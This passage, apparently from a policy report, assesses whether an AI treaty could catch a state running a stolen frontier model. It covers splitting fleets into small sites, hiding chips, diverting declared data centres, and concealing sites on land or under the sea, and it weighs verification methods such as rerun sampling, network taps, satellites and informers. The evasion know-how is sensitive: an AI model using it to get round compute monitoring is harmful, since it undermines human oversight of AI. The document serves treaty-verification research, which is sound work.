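### Splitting the fleet into small sites

A state that wanted 1,000 H100-equivalents without registering any of them could spread them across 63 sites of up to 16 each. It would need 625 sites for 10,000 and 6,250 for 100,000. The memory limit raises the number of sites for chips with more memory than an H100. If each site had one server of eight H200s, 1,000 H100-equivalents would take 125 sites and 10,000 would take 1,250.

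Inference is easier to split across sites than training, because copies of a model used for inference exchange only text, while copies being trained have to keep combining their changes to the weights. For a 5-trillion-parameter model, one full set of changes at 16 bits is 10 TB, which takes 53 minutes to send at 25 gigabits per second. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that newer methods cut this traffic about 500-fold, but the experiments it cites trained models of no more than a billion parameters on four servers.

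Training the 5-trillion-parameter model would also take far more memory than running it. The 80 TB required would fill 63 sites instead of three. A training run is of little use until the model is good enough, whereas a fleet doing inference produces results from its first day. If inspectors closed one of 63 inference sites, the state would lose less than 2% of its capacity, or about 5% if that site shared its copy of the model with two others.

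Such sharing would be necessary for the 5-trillion-parameter model, because no single site under the limit could hold it. Each of three sites could hold a third of the layers, since splitting every layer between cities would be far too slow. The first site would do its part of the calculation for a token and pass the result to the second, and so on. If data took 10 milliseconds to travel between sites, the transfers would add about 30 milliseconds per token to the 50 that the H100s spend reading weights. Each agent could then write about 12 tokens per second, which is slow but usable. The three sites could work on different groups of requests at the same time, so none would have to be idle.

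Assuming 30 KB per token, and eight tokens read for each one written, 48 H100s would send about 3.4 gigabits per second from one site to the next. That is well below the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft treats machines as a single cluster, but far more than the few kilobytes of text per second that a complete copy of the model would write. Steady traffic between the same three addresses might also attract attention.

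Small sites would also waste capacity. The best throughput for DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from racks of 72 chips, and each rack counts as about 166 H100-equivalents. A state limited to single servers would probably get closer to the low estimate of 30 written tokens per second per H100-equivalent than to the central estimate of 100. Work that would take 63 sites at the central rate could then take about 200 sites.

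### What the ban covers, and why a ban is not detection

The MIRI draft can count small sites together, because it treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips are "networked to perform workloads together". Three sites that share one copy of a model clearly meet the last condition, and 63 sites that receive parts of the same software audit from a central computer most likely do too.

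The treaty's wording is less clear about sites that each run a complete copy of the model and have no connection with one another. A courier could bring each site a drive of intercepted messages and take away the results. Those sites would not be networked, but another article forbids governments to break up clusters or hide chips to avoid registration, or to keep chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. A government that deliberately set up 63 such sites would therefore break the treaty even if each site looked legal by itself.

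That helps only after someone discovers what the government has done. MIRI writes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector who found one site with 16 H100s would see a legal amount of hardware. To prove a violation, the inspector would need records, witnesses or network traffic linking that site to others.

MIRI thinks that a secret training network would probably be discovered anyway. The coalition would locate most existing chips when the treaty began, and technicians would have to visit every site, so any technician could report the network. Inspectors could also find traffic linking one site to the rest. But this argument depends on the network having tens of thousands of sites. The fleet for 1,000 cyber agents needs about 38, which means that far fewer people would know about it and its sites would send much less data to one another.

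Seferis and Fist are also optimistic about detecting split workloads, but their method is for developers who divide a training run between cloud accounts to avoid reporting it. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training, and that these companies record each customer's hardware use and network traffic and report large jobs. Matching these records could reveal that several jobs belong together. A state with its own hidden servers would keep no such records for others to compare.

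The method would not be much better at finding a stolen model on rented servers. It sorts jobs into training, inference and work unrelated to AI, then looks for training runs, including some disguised as inference. A thief using the model only for inference would have no training to disguise. Seferis and Fist also count the method as a success if it stretches an evader's training run to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then, but a thief who already has a trained model avoids that delay. Identity checks might still expose a foreign agency renting servers through a front company.

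### Would lower limits be worth the burden?

Lowering the limits to 8 H100-equivalents and 640 GB per site would make a state spread a fleet of 1,000 across 125 sites instead of 63. The lower memory limit would matter more than the lower computing limit, because no unregistered site could then hold a complete copy of even DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its published precision. Raising the limit to 64 H100s would let each unregistered site hold a complete copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model.

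The existing limit covers more owners than the comparison with 16 H100s suggests. A server with eight B200s counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, so an organisation with only one would have to register it. Under the MIRI draft, governments would update the register at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. They would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count until officials had certified their destruction. Some owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider acceptable because cloud customers already work this way.

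People with computers at home would have little to fear at first, because it would take more than 40 gaming cards with 32 GB each to exceed the memory limit. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated a similar plan in August 2026 and mostly worried about what would come later. One reader, who builds home computers from old server parts, expects today's expensive chips to become affordable and would accept no restriction on anything that can run from an ordinary 120-volt outlet. Such an outlet can power about two H100s, well below a limit of 8.

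Any room below the limit could disappear quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If the limit fell at the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two in two years. They propose banning the research behind this trend, partly to avoid having to monitor consumer computers.

Lowering the memory limit to 640 GB looks more useful against theft than a large cut in the arithmetic limit. Nearly all home users would remain exempt, but a single server with eight H200s would need registering, and a university department or mid-sized company could easily own one. The benefit depends on finding sites that break the new limit, and Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

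## Could a state obtain the chips without being noticed?

A state can build a secret fleet from undeclared chips that it owned before the treaty began or bought or made afterwards. It can also run the stolen model in declared data centres and disguise it as permitted inference, in which case it may not need a hidden site.

### Chips that nobody has traced

Manufacturers had sold about 20.2 million frontier AI chips by the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They give no calculation for this estimate, so the true figure could be several times higher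 or lower.

The chips in this count are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies the same total of 20 million. The missing million can therefore be compared directly with the estimated fleets. The central estimates for all the military, cyber and research fleets add up to about 66,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of a million. Even the upper ends of their ranges add up to a third of it.

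The count is also a year old. The five largest makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If shipments have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock is now about 53 million H100-equivalents, and the same missing share would be 2.6 million.

No single state has all of these chips. Most of them probably belong to small cloud companies, universities and other firms that would declare them if a treaty required it. The million measures how incomplete a register based on public information might be.

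### An owner is not a location

Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that it estimated chip numbers from manufacturers' revenue and divided the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and company accounts. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown so fast. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. If the estimate of 1.12 million chips for China is equally uncertain, the true number could be from 0.8 to 1.6 million, and a declaration that left out 100,000 chips would look plausible.

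Koopmanschap and Barten treat the missing million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, because a state could also hide chips whose owners are known, and public researchers often don't know where those chips are. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten report.

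A treaty's inspectors would have better information, including manufacturers' sales records, but even a manufacturer can have trouble finding chips it has sold. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

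Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if every chip was where it should have been, the first audit missed more than a third of them. Those 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, more than the central estimates for all the fleets combined.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

US export controls are a partial test of how a treaty might work, because the United States has tried to keep advanced chips out of China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

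The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are close, but each depends on a guess. The assumed detection rate is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

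Customs records can also reveal smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest US smuggling indictment, the difference of $3.2 billion would be enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A government hiding a treaty violation would probably not publish its half of such records.

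Most smuggled chips first went to buyers outside China, so they are probably already among the 3.36 million that Epoch AI attributes to other owners. Adding the 660,000 to the missing million would therefore count many chips twice.

A single purchase can supply a small fleet. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s that reached China according to a plea deal, which is more than the central estimate of the number needed to read a day's intercepts and images. Another order, of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, was large enough that Nvidia inspected the site, yet it still appears on the list of smuggling cases. The list also includes a Shenzhen merchant's 60 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. They count as only 19 H100-equivalents, but if they were the 80 GB version, they would have enough memory to hold the 5-trillion-parameter model.

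A treaty could do better than export controls, because selling controlled chips is legal inside China and dealers can advertise there. A treaty that China had signed would presumably end that. But a state secretly running a stolen model would have a strong reason to protect its own suppliers. Investigators also tend to discover smuggling afterwards, when they catch a repeat offender and learn of earlier shipments, and by then the chips could have been running for a year.

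### Chips that China makes itself

China can make its own chips, so it doesn't depend on smugglers. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. The Institute for Progress, as cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in all of 2026, or roughly 140,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since four quarters at the late-2025 rate would come to about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Even the lowest figure is twice what all the central estimates for the fleets require.

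Legal imports add less. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026 under licences that the US government began to allow in December 2025. That is still more than any of the central estimates.

The table compares the fleets with the missing million and with Huawei's output at its late-2025 rate. The fleet sizes are the central estimates, and the third column uses the top of each range.

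| Use | Fleet in H100-equivalents | Share of a million chips | Share at the top of the range | Huawei output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model | 48 | 0.005% | 0.009% | Under 1 hour |
| Cyber campaign like that of 2025 | 130 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 2 hours |
| Headquarters staff | 210 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 4 hours |
| 1,000 cyber agents | 600 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 10 hours |
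| War-gaming | 700 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 12 hours |
| Intercepts and imagery | 1,200 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 20 hours |
| Audit of a nation's software | 4,700 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3 days |
| Agents for 1,000 AI researchers | 10,000 | 1% | 9.7% | 7 days |
| Experiments for 1,000 agents | 18,000 | 1.8% | 12% | 13 days |
| A problem like Navier–Stokes | 30,000 | 3% | 3% | 21 days |

China could therefore get enough chips for any of these fleets. A state without chip factories would have to buy its chips, and buying enough for the larger research fleets would take an operation on the scale of the biggest known smuggling cases.

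### Why tracking new chips comes too late

Inspectors could follow new chips closely because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and close any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. If these measures failed, governments could halt production.

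Koopmanschap and Barten expect this system to work, and it could do so even under a very low threshold because it tracks each chip individually. But tracking starts at the factory, so it can't find chips that left before the treaty began. For those chips, inspectors depend on the owner's declaration and on their own searches. If the tracking of new chips were perfect, the hidden stock couldn't grow, and inspectors would have to find it only once.

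Existing AI chips would generally remain useful for several years, and better software can make old chips more productive, as it did with the B200. A state planning to cheat could also buy chips while governments were still negotiating the treaty, when it would not have to report them.

Tracking would be hardest to trust where the suspected state owns the factory. If Huawei reported a small share of working chips as defective and inspectors missed 5% of its output, the state would gain between 7,000 and 18,500 H100-equivalents a year, based on the Institute for Progress's production estimates. Those chips could supply enough computing power for a national software audit every year. The MIRI draft's rule that the destruction of broken chips must be certified would partly address this problem.

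### Using declared chips for undeclared work

A state with a large declared fleet could avoid most of this trouble. If China declared the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to it, and the treaty allowed inference, diverting 1% would give it 11,200. The chips would already have power, cooling and staff, and satellite images would show only a data centre that inspectors already knew about.

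How easily a state could obtain the chips unnoticed depends on what inspectors can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into verifying that the operator described its declared work accurately and verifying that known data centres did no other work. The operator would supply a record of its work, such as which registered model answered which requests and on which chips. Inspectors would then look for discrepancies.

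A site's power use roughly indicates how much computing it is doing, because a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. If the declared work explains only 80% of the power use, something else may be running there. The check is weaker for small diversions at large sites. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 megawatts of power capacity for AI equipment, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The fleet for a national software audit would draw about 5 megawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for a mix of Nvidia chips, or less than 2% of the campus's capacity. The share would be somewhat higher with Huawei's chips, which are less efficient. The fleet for a headquarters staff would draw less than 0.1% of the capacity.

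Verifiers could learn more by recording network traffic with taps, which are devices attached to the cables between machines. Heavy traffic between separate copies of a model could reveal hidden training. Machines using a stolen model only for inference would exchange much the same kinds of data as machines running a permitted one, so verifiers would have to check the contents of the traffic as well as its volume.

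### Rerunning a sample of the work

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to do this without revealing a state's secrets to its rivals. The taps would turn all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying data, and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to enter the matching data into a sealed, jointly guarded computer system. That system could rerun the declared model on the same prompts, compare the outputs and report only whether they matched.

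Random sampling can be very effective. If a share *d* of the recorded requests went to the stolen model and the verifier reran *n* of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If 1% of requests were diverted, 300 reruns would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Reaching the same chance with 0.1% diverted would take about 3,000 reruns, which is few for a system designed to screen millions of jobs a day.

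The formula assumes that the taps record every request and that verifiers can reliably tell the two models apart by rerunning requests. Two runs of the same model can produce slightly different outputs because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Verifiers must therefore tolerate small mismatches, though a different model would normally produce much larger ones. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

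A careful thief would try to keep the diverted work out of the records. Verifiers would then have to find a network tap that had missed some traffic, or power use beyond what the declared work required.

The state could also register the stolen model as its own. Every rerun would then match, because the declared model did produce the outputs. The sealed system that protects honest developers' secrets would also hide the theft. Comparing hashes of the model's weights with the original developer's wouldn't help much, since a little extra training would change the hashes. Verifiers could test the model with a secret passphrase inside the sealed system, but this would work only if the developer had trained the model to recognise the passphrase before the theft and the thief hadn't trained the response away.

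Verifiers could thus establish that a particular model produced a particular output, but they could not tell from this where the model came from. They could learn what the state used it for only if the treaty let them read the text, which a state is unlikely to allow for military planning.

### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three that depend on technology and three that depend on people. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

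| Layer | What it could reveal about a stolen model | What exists | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Some versions are common in today's chips | Designs that rival states can trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The idea suits existing chips | Suitable taps, and a way to verify a whole workload from its traffic |
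| Power meters and other sensors | More work than the operator declared | The idea suits existing chips | Accurate predictions of power use, and defences against code written to fool a rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Orders to run an undeclared model | Precedents; little preparation needed | Evidence of how well they work, which depends on the staff's number and loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Precedents; little preparation needed | Evidence that staff can't lie successfully |
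| National intelligence | Any of the above | Agencies already do this kind of work | Findings that other countries can check |

According to Baker and colleagues, a state could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty that began soon would therefore have to rely mostly on people. That is a disadvantage in detecting inference with a stolen model, because only the few engineers who loaded the model would need to know which one it was, and the rest of the data centre's staff might not know.

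The proposal also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would include most of the research fleets and a national software audit. The central estimates for a headquarters staff, war-gaming and 1,000 cyber agents are all below 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a system that met its design goals could still miss these uses.

### The risk of cheating in front of inspectors

Diversion leaves evidence where inspectors already work. A hidden site has no taps, no rival's cameras and no records that the operator must produce on demand. At a declared site, the hashes would remain on file, so verifiers could check old work years later, perhaps with better methods. According to the working draft, a state that wants to stay in the treaty has to avoid discovery every time, because verifiers need to catch it only once. If the chance of discovery were 2% each month, to take an illustrative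 figure, the state would have slightly under a 50% chance of going undetected for three years.

This is a good argument for putting chips in monitored data centres, but it depends on how verifiers treat ambiguous results. A mismatch could come from cheating, faulty memory or a mistake in the checking software. Monitoring won't deter anyone if states dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but treating each one as a violation would produce so many false alarms that the treaty would collapse. The draft calls for tests to show which false alarms are typical, and for agreed steps that let inspectors see progressively more until they can identify the cause.

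Inspectors would also have a cruder method that works today. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, operators would switch off any hardware that couldn't be verified, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. This would stop a stolen model along with everything else on those chips. It would seriously disrupt a country whose businesses and hospitals relied on the same data centres, so governments might hesitate to use it over a discrepancy of 1 or 2%.

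Diversion is therefore most attractive to a state with a very large lawful fleet of chips. A state with only 10,000 declared H100-equivalents would have to divert nearly half of them to audit a nation's software in a month, and even a crude power meter could detect that.

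## Would the buildings that house the fleet be detectable?

A state that keeps its fleet out of declared data centres needs an undeclared site with electricity, cooling equipment, builders and staff. Other treaty members could look for these signs through informers, inspections and national technical means, which are a state's own methods of monitoring others remotely, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Satellite images would probably reveal an undisguised site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They would probably miss one of 1,000, which is enough for a headquarters staff, 1,000 war games a day or 1,000 cyber agents.

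### Cooling and power

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a bigger fleet needs more cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what this equipment would look like for fleets of different sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of heat. Operators normally do this with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside such a small building therefore looks unusual from above.

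Air-cooled chillers can cool a fleet of 1,000 H100-equivalents. They are long boxes that sit on a roof or concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have them. A fleet of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and the kind of unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings can cool it.

Electricity records also become less useful as the site gets smaller. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres use almost as much power at night as by day, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of 10 megawatts therefore narrows the search without identifying the site. A one-megawatt site is hard to tell from a hospital or cold store, and a 100-kilowatt site from millions of ordinary customers. The search also depends on the suspected state's electricity companies handing over their records, which won't show power the state generates at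 the site.

The table adds MIRI's judgments, from its treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

| Site in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles | How hard it is to find, in MIRI's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Unclear |
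| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | The same, on a much larger scale | Very large data centres, heavy industry | Easy |

### How firm is the limit of 10 megawatts?

The limit rests mainly on one program, by Joshua Clymer, that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and even a program that recognises half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't establish where in that range the program starts to fail. The fleet for a national software audit, at nearly 5 megawatts,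 falls in this gap.

Finding a data centre somewhere in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million would produce 10,000 false leads. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* reports that Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, warns that it could miss many sites below 100 megawatts because no news report, rumour or database mentions them.

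MIRI's researchers estimate a similar limit. The treaty notes suggest that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Neither estimate comes from a test. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the agencies develop ways to monitor a country's AI computing without its cooperation, which suggests that the institute doesn't consider their present methods good enough.

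More efficient chips will make detection harder. The proposed treaties count computation, but satellites detect the effects of heat, and new chips do more computation for the same heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 in 2028.

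### Each fleet at a single site

The next table applies these limits to the estimated fleets, assuming the state keeps each fleet at one site and uses chips about as efficient as today's. The last two columns are judgments based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. They cover only what others could detect from outside, through images and power use.

| Use | Fleet in H100-equivalents (range) | Nearest size on the common scale | Detection if undisguised | Detection if disguised |
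|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model | 48 (48–88) | 100 | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Cyber campaign like that of 2025 | 130 (50–260) | 100 | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Headquarters staff | 210 (50–3,000) | 100 | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 cyber agents | 600 (120–3,000) | 1,000 | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| War-gaming | 700 (50–7,000) | 1,000 | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
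| Intercepts and imagery | 1,200 (50–46,000) | 1,000 | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Audit of a nation's software | 4,700 (470–23,000) | 10,000 | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Agents for 1,000 AI researchers | 10,000 (1,200–97,000) | 10,000 | Likely | Uncertain |
| Experiments for 1,000 agents | 18,000 (1,800–124,000) | 10,000 | Likely | Uncertain |
| A problem like Navier–Stokes | 30,000 (3,700–30,000) | 10,000 | Likely | Uncertain |

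The ranges matter most for intercepts and imagery, because a site at the top of those ranges would be hard to miss unless the state disguised it.

### How running a model differs from training one

The United Nations brief on verification cites detectability as one reason to govern AI through computing power, but its argument is about large-scale development, which puts many chips in one place. A state running a stolen model can instead spread separate copies across many sites.

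A state that has already decided to break the treaty also doesn't need to keep each site within MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A site of 1,000 has room for six of the 72-chip racks that give the best throughput, and it can look like a hotel from above. Thirty such sites would hold the fleet for a problem like Navier–Stokes, instead of 1,875 sites of 16, so the state would have far fewer places to guard and maintain. But inspectors who found a site of 1,000 would have clear evidence of a violation, whereas a site of 16 is legal by itself. The newest racks also need liquid cooling, which might look distinctive, though Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the difference.

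Network traffic would do little to reveal the buildings. The 30,000 H100-equivalents would generate about 500,000 tokens per second and, at eight input tokens for each output token, process about 4 million input tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 16 megabits per second going out and 127 coming in. The average American home connection can handle 57 out and 310 in, according to figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Satellite images take up much more data than text. Transmitting images of a million square kilometres a day would need about one gigabit per second if each pixel took one byte, although a courier could carry the images on drives instead.

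Internet traffic might not reveal training either. Rahman, a MIRI researcher, calculates that sites training a large model together could each use less than 40 megabits per second, and could vary the flow to make it look like other traffic. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes.

One disadvantage of running a model, for the evader, is that it has to continue for as long as the state wants the benefit. The state can scatter its chips after a training run ends, but a headquarters staff needs its fleet every working day for years. Rahman points out that the chance of exposure through informers, inspections and financial investigations builds up over time. An evader can finish sooner by using more chips, but then there are more sites and more spending for someone to notice.

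The same choice applies to some uses of a stolen model. A national software audit takes 4,700 H100-equivalents for a month or fewer than 400 for a year. The slower audit draws about 0.4 megawatts instead of nearly 5, so satellites would almost certainly miss it, but informers would have twelve times as long to come forward. The faster audit still carries some risk after it ends, because the state has to store the chips.

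### Hiding a site on land

All of this assumes that the state doesn't try to disguise the buildings. If it does, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also admit that little research exists on concealment, so the upper end is very uncertain.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but a state can refuse to let them fly over. A state can also generate power without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One of these could supply most of the fleets in the table.

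A state could put the chips in a mine or dig a space for them. Sensors can detect vibration from underground cooling pumps and fans, but only from close to the site, so they are mainly useful for checking a site that is already suspected. The state could also fit vibration dampers.

An ordinary industrial building would probably be simpler to use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes this as easier than building under the sea, because the equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and workers coming and going would surprise nobody. A military base could be even better for a small fleet, since it already has guards, generators and restricted airspace. A container with 100 H100s could run two copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model, and a lorry could take it away before inspectors arrived.

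### Under the sea

Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed steel pods on the seabed. The run would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which would be feasible to supply, and seawater would cool the pods. If each pod used two megawatts, the site would have 75 to 100 pods and cover up to nine hectares.

An underwater data centre would be hard to detect once it was running. At the depth of today's commercial pods, about 35 metres, even a current of 0.17 metres per second could dilute the heat until any warming at the surface was within natural variation. In calm water the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so the state would have to avoid sheltered bays and lakes. The transformers would hum, but listening devices would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick it up, usually inside the state's own territorial waters. Ships,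 wind farms and pumping stations also make a similar sound.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Most of these ships broadcast their positions, and satellites can look for any that stop broadcasting. Satellites can also watch the few shipyards that can build the pods.

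The biggest obstacle Teague and colleagues found was maintenance. Technicians have to unplug and reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and replace failed parts by hand. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of sending people down, but training would still take much longer.

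Running a stolen model would probably avoid most of this obstacle, though this is a deduction, because Teague and colleagues studied only training. A fault during training can stop the whole run until the operator restarts it from a saved version, whereas a fault while running a model stops one copy and the others carry on. At Meta's fault rate, a fleet of 100,000 H100s would have a fault every half hour, but each would stop only one of about 2,000 copies.

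If each fault permanently disabled one chip, the fleet would still lose 30% of its chips in two years, or about 94% if each fault disabled a whole server of eight. The true loss should be lower, because operators can clear some faults by restarting a machine remotely. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years and lost less than 1% of them, an eighth of the usual rate on land. Nobody could repair the failed servers, so they stayed switched off while the others took over their work. Natick's low failure rate is encouraging for an evader, but its servers contained no GPUs.

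A state willing to lose some chips could therefore leave its pods alone for a year or two, avoiding the regular ship visits that Teague and colleagues expect to expose a training site. It would still need cables and pods, but far fewer than a training site would. One two-megawatt pod could hold at least 1,000 H100s, enough for 1,000 cyber agents. The Chinese company Highlander already runs commercial pods off Hainan and plans to have 100, so one more might not attract attention.

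Tolerating faults helps just as much on land, where construction is easier to hide. Neighbours would notice little about a locked container or basement that technicians rarely visit. The sea is therefore a poor choice for most of the fleets. Teague and colleagues reached the same conclusion about training.

### Informers

For small sites, people are probably a better source of evidence than satellites. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could offer rewards and anonymity to anyone who reports a violation, and could give employees regular meetings with inspectors so that their government can't easily silence them. Interviews with staff would help less, because a state wouldn't put the people at a secret site on the interview list.

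Informers are most likely to come from projects that need a lot of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 credits 529 and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254, and all three figures exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A state that steals a model skips most of that work. At Meta's fault rate, a fleet of 600 H100s would have about two faults a week, which a few technicians could handle. Running 1,000 cyber agents would take 170 to 280 operators, who would know they were using a powerful model but wouldn't need to know where it came from or where it ran.

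If everyone who knew the secret had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one person would report it that year would be 2% in a group of 20 and 63% in a group of 1,000. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. A state that chooses loyal staff and watches them closely would lower the chance. Baker and colleagues add that automation could reduce the number of people involved, and a stolen model might take over some of the engineers' work.

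Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the state's permission. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with disinformation and noise. It also warns that AI could help security services predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. Agencies might also intercept messages about the project, even if they can't recognise the model's own traffic. The theft could provide the best lead, because a developer that noticed it could tell its government which model to look for and perhaps which state to watch.

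### Inspections

According to MIRI's treaty notes, governments could find small clusters by checking sales records, interviewing technicians who build data centres and sending the police to investigate. These methods should work well against a company or university that hides its chips, but much less well when the government doing the searching is itself hiding the fleet. The notes acknowledge that international oversight of the search may not be enough in that case.

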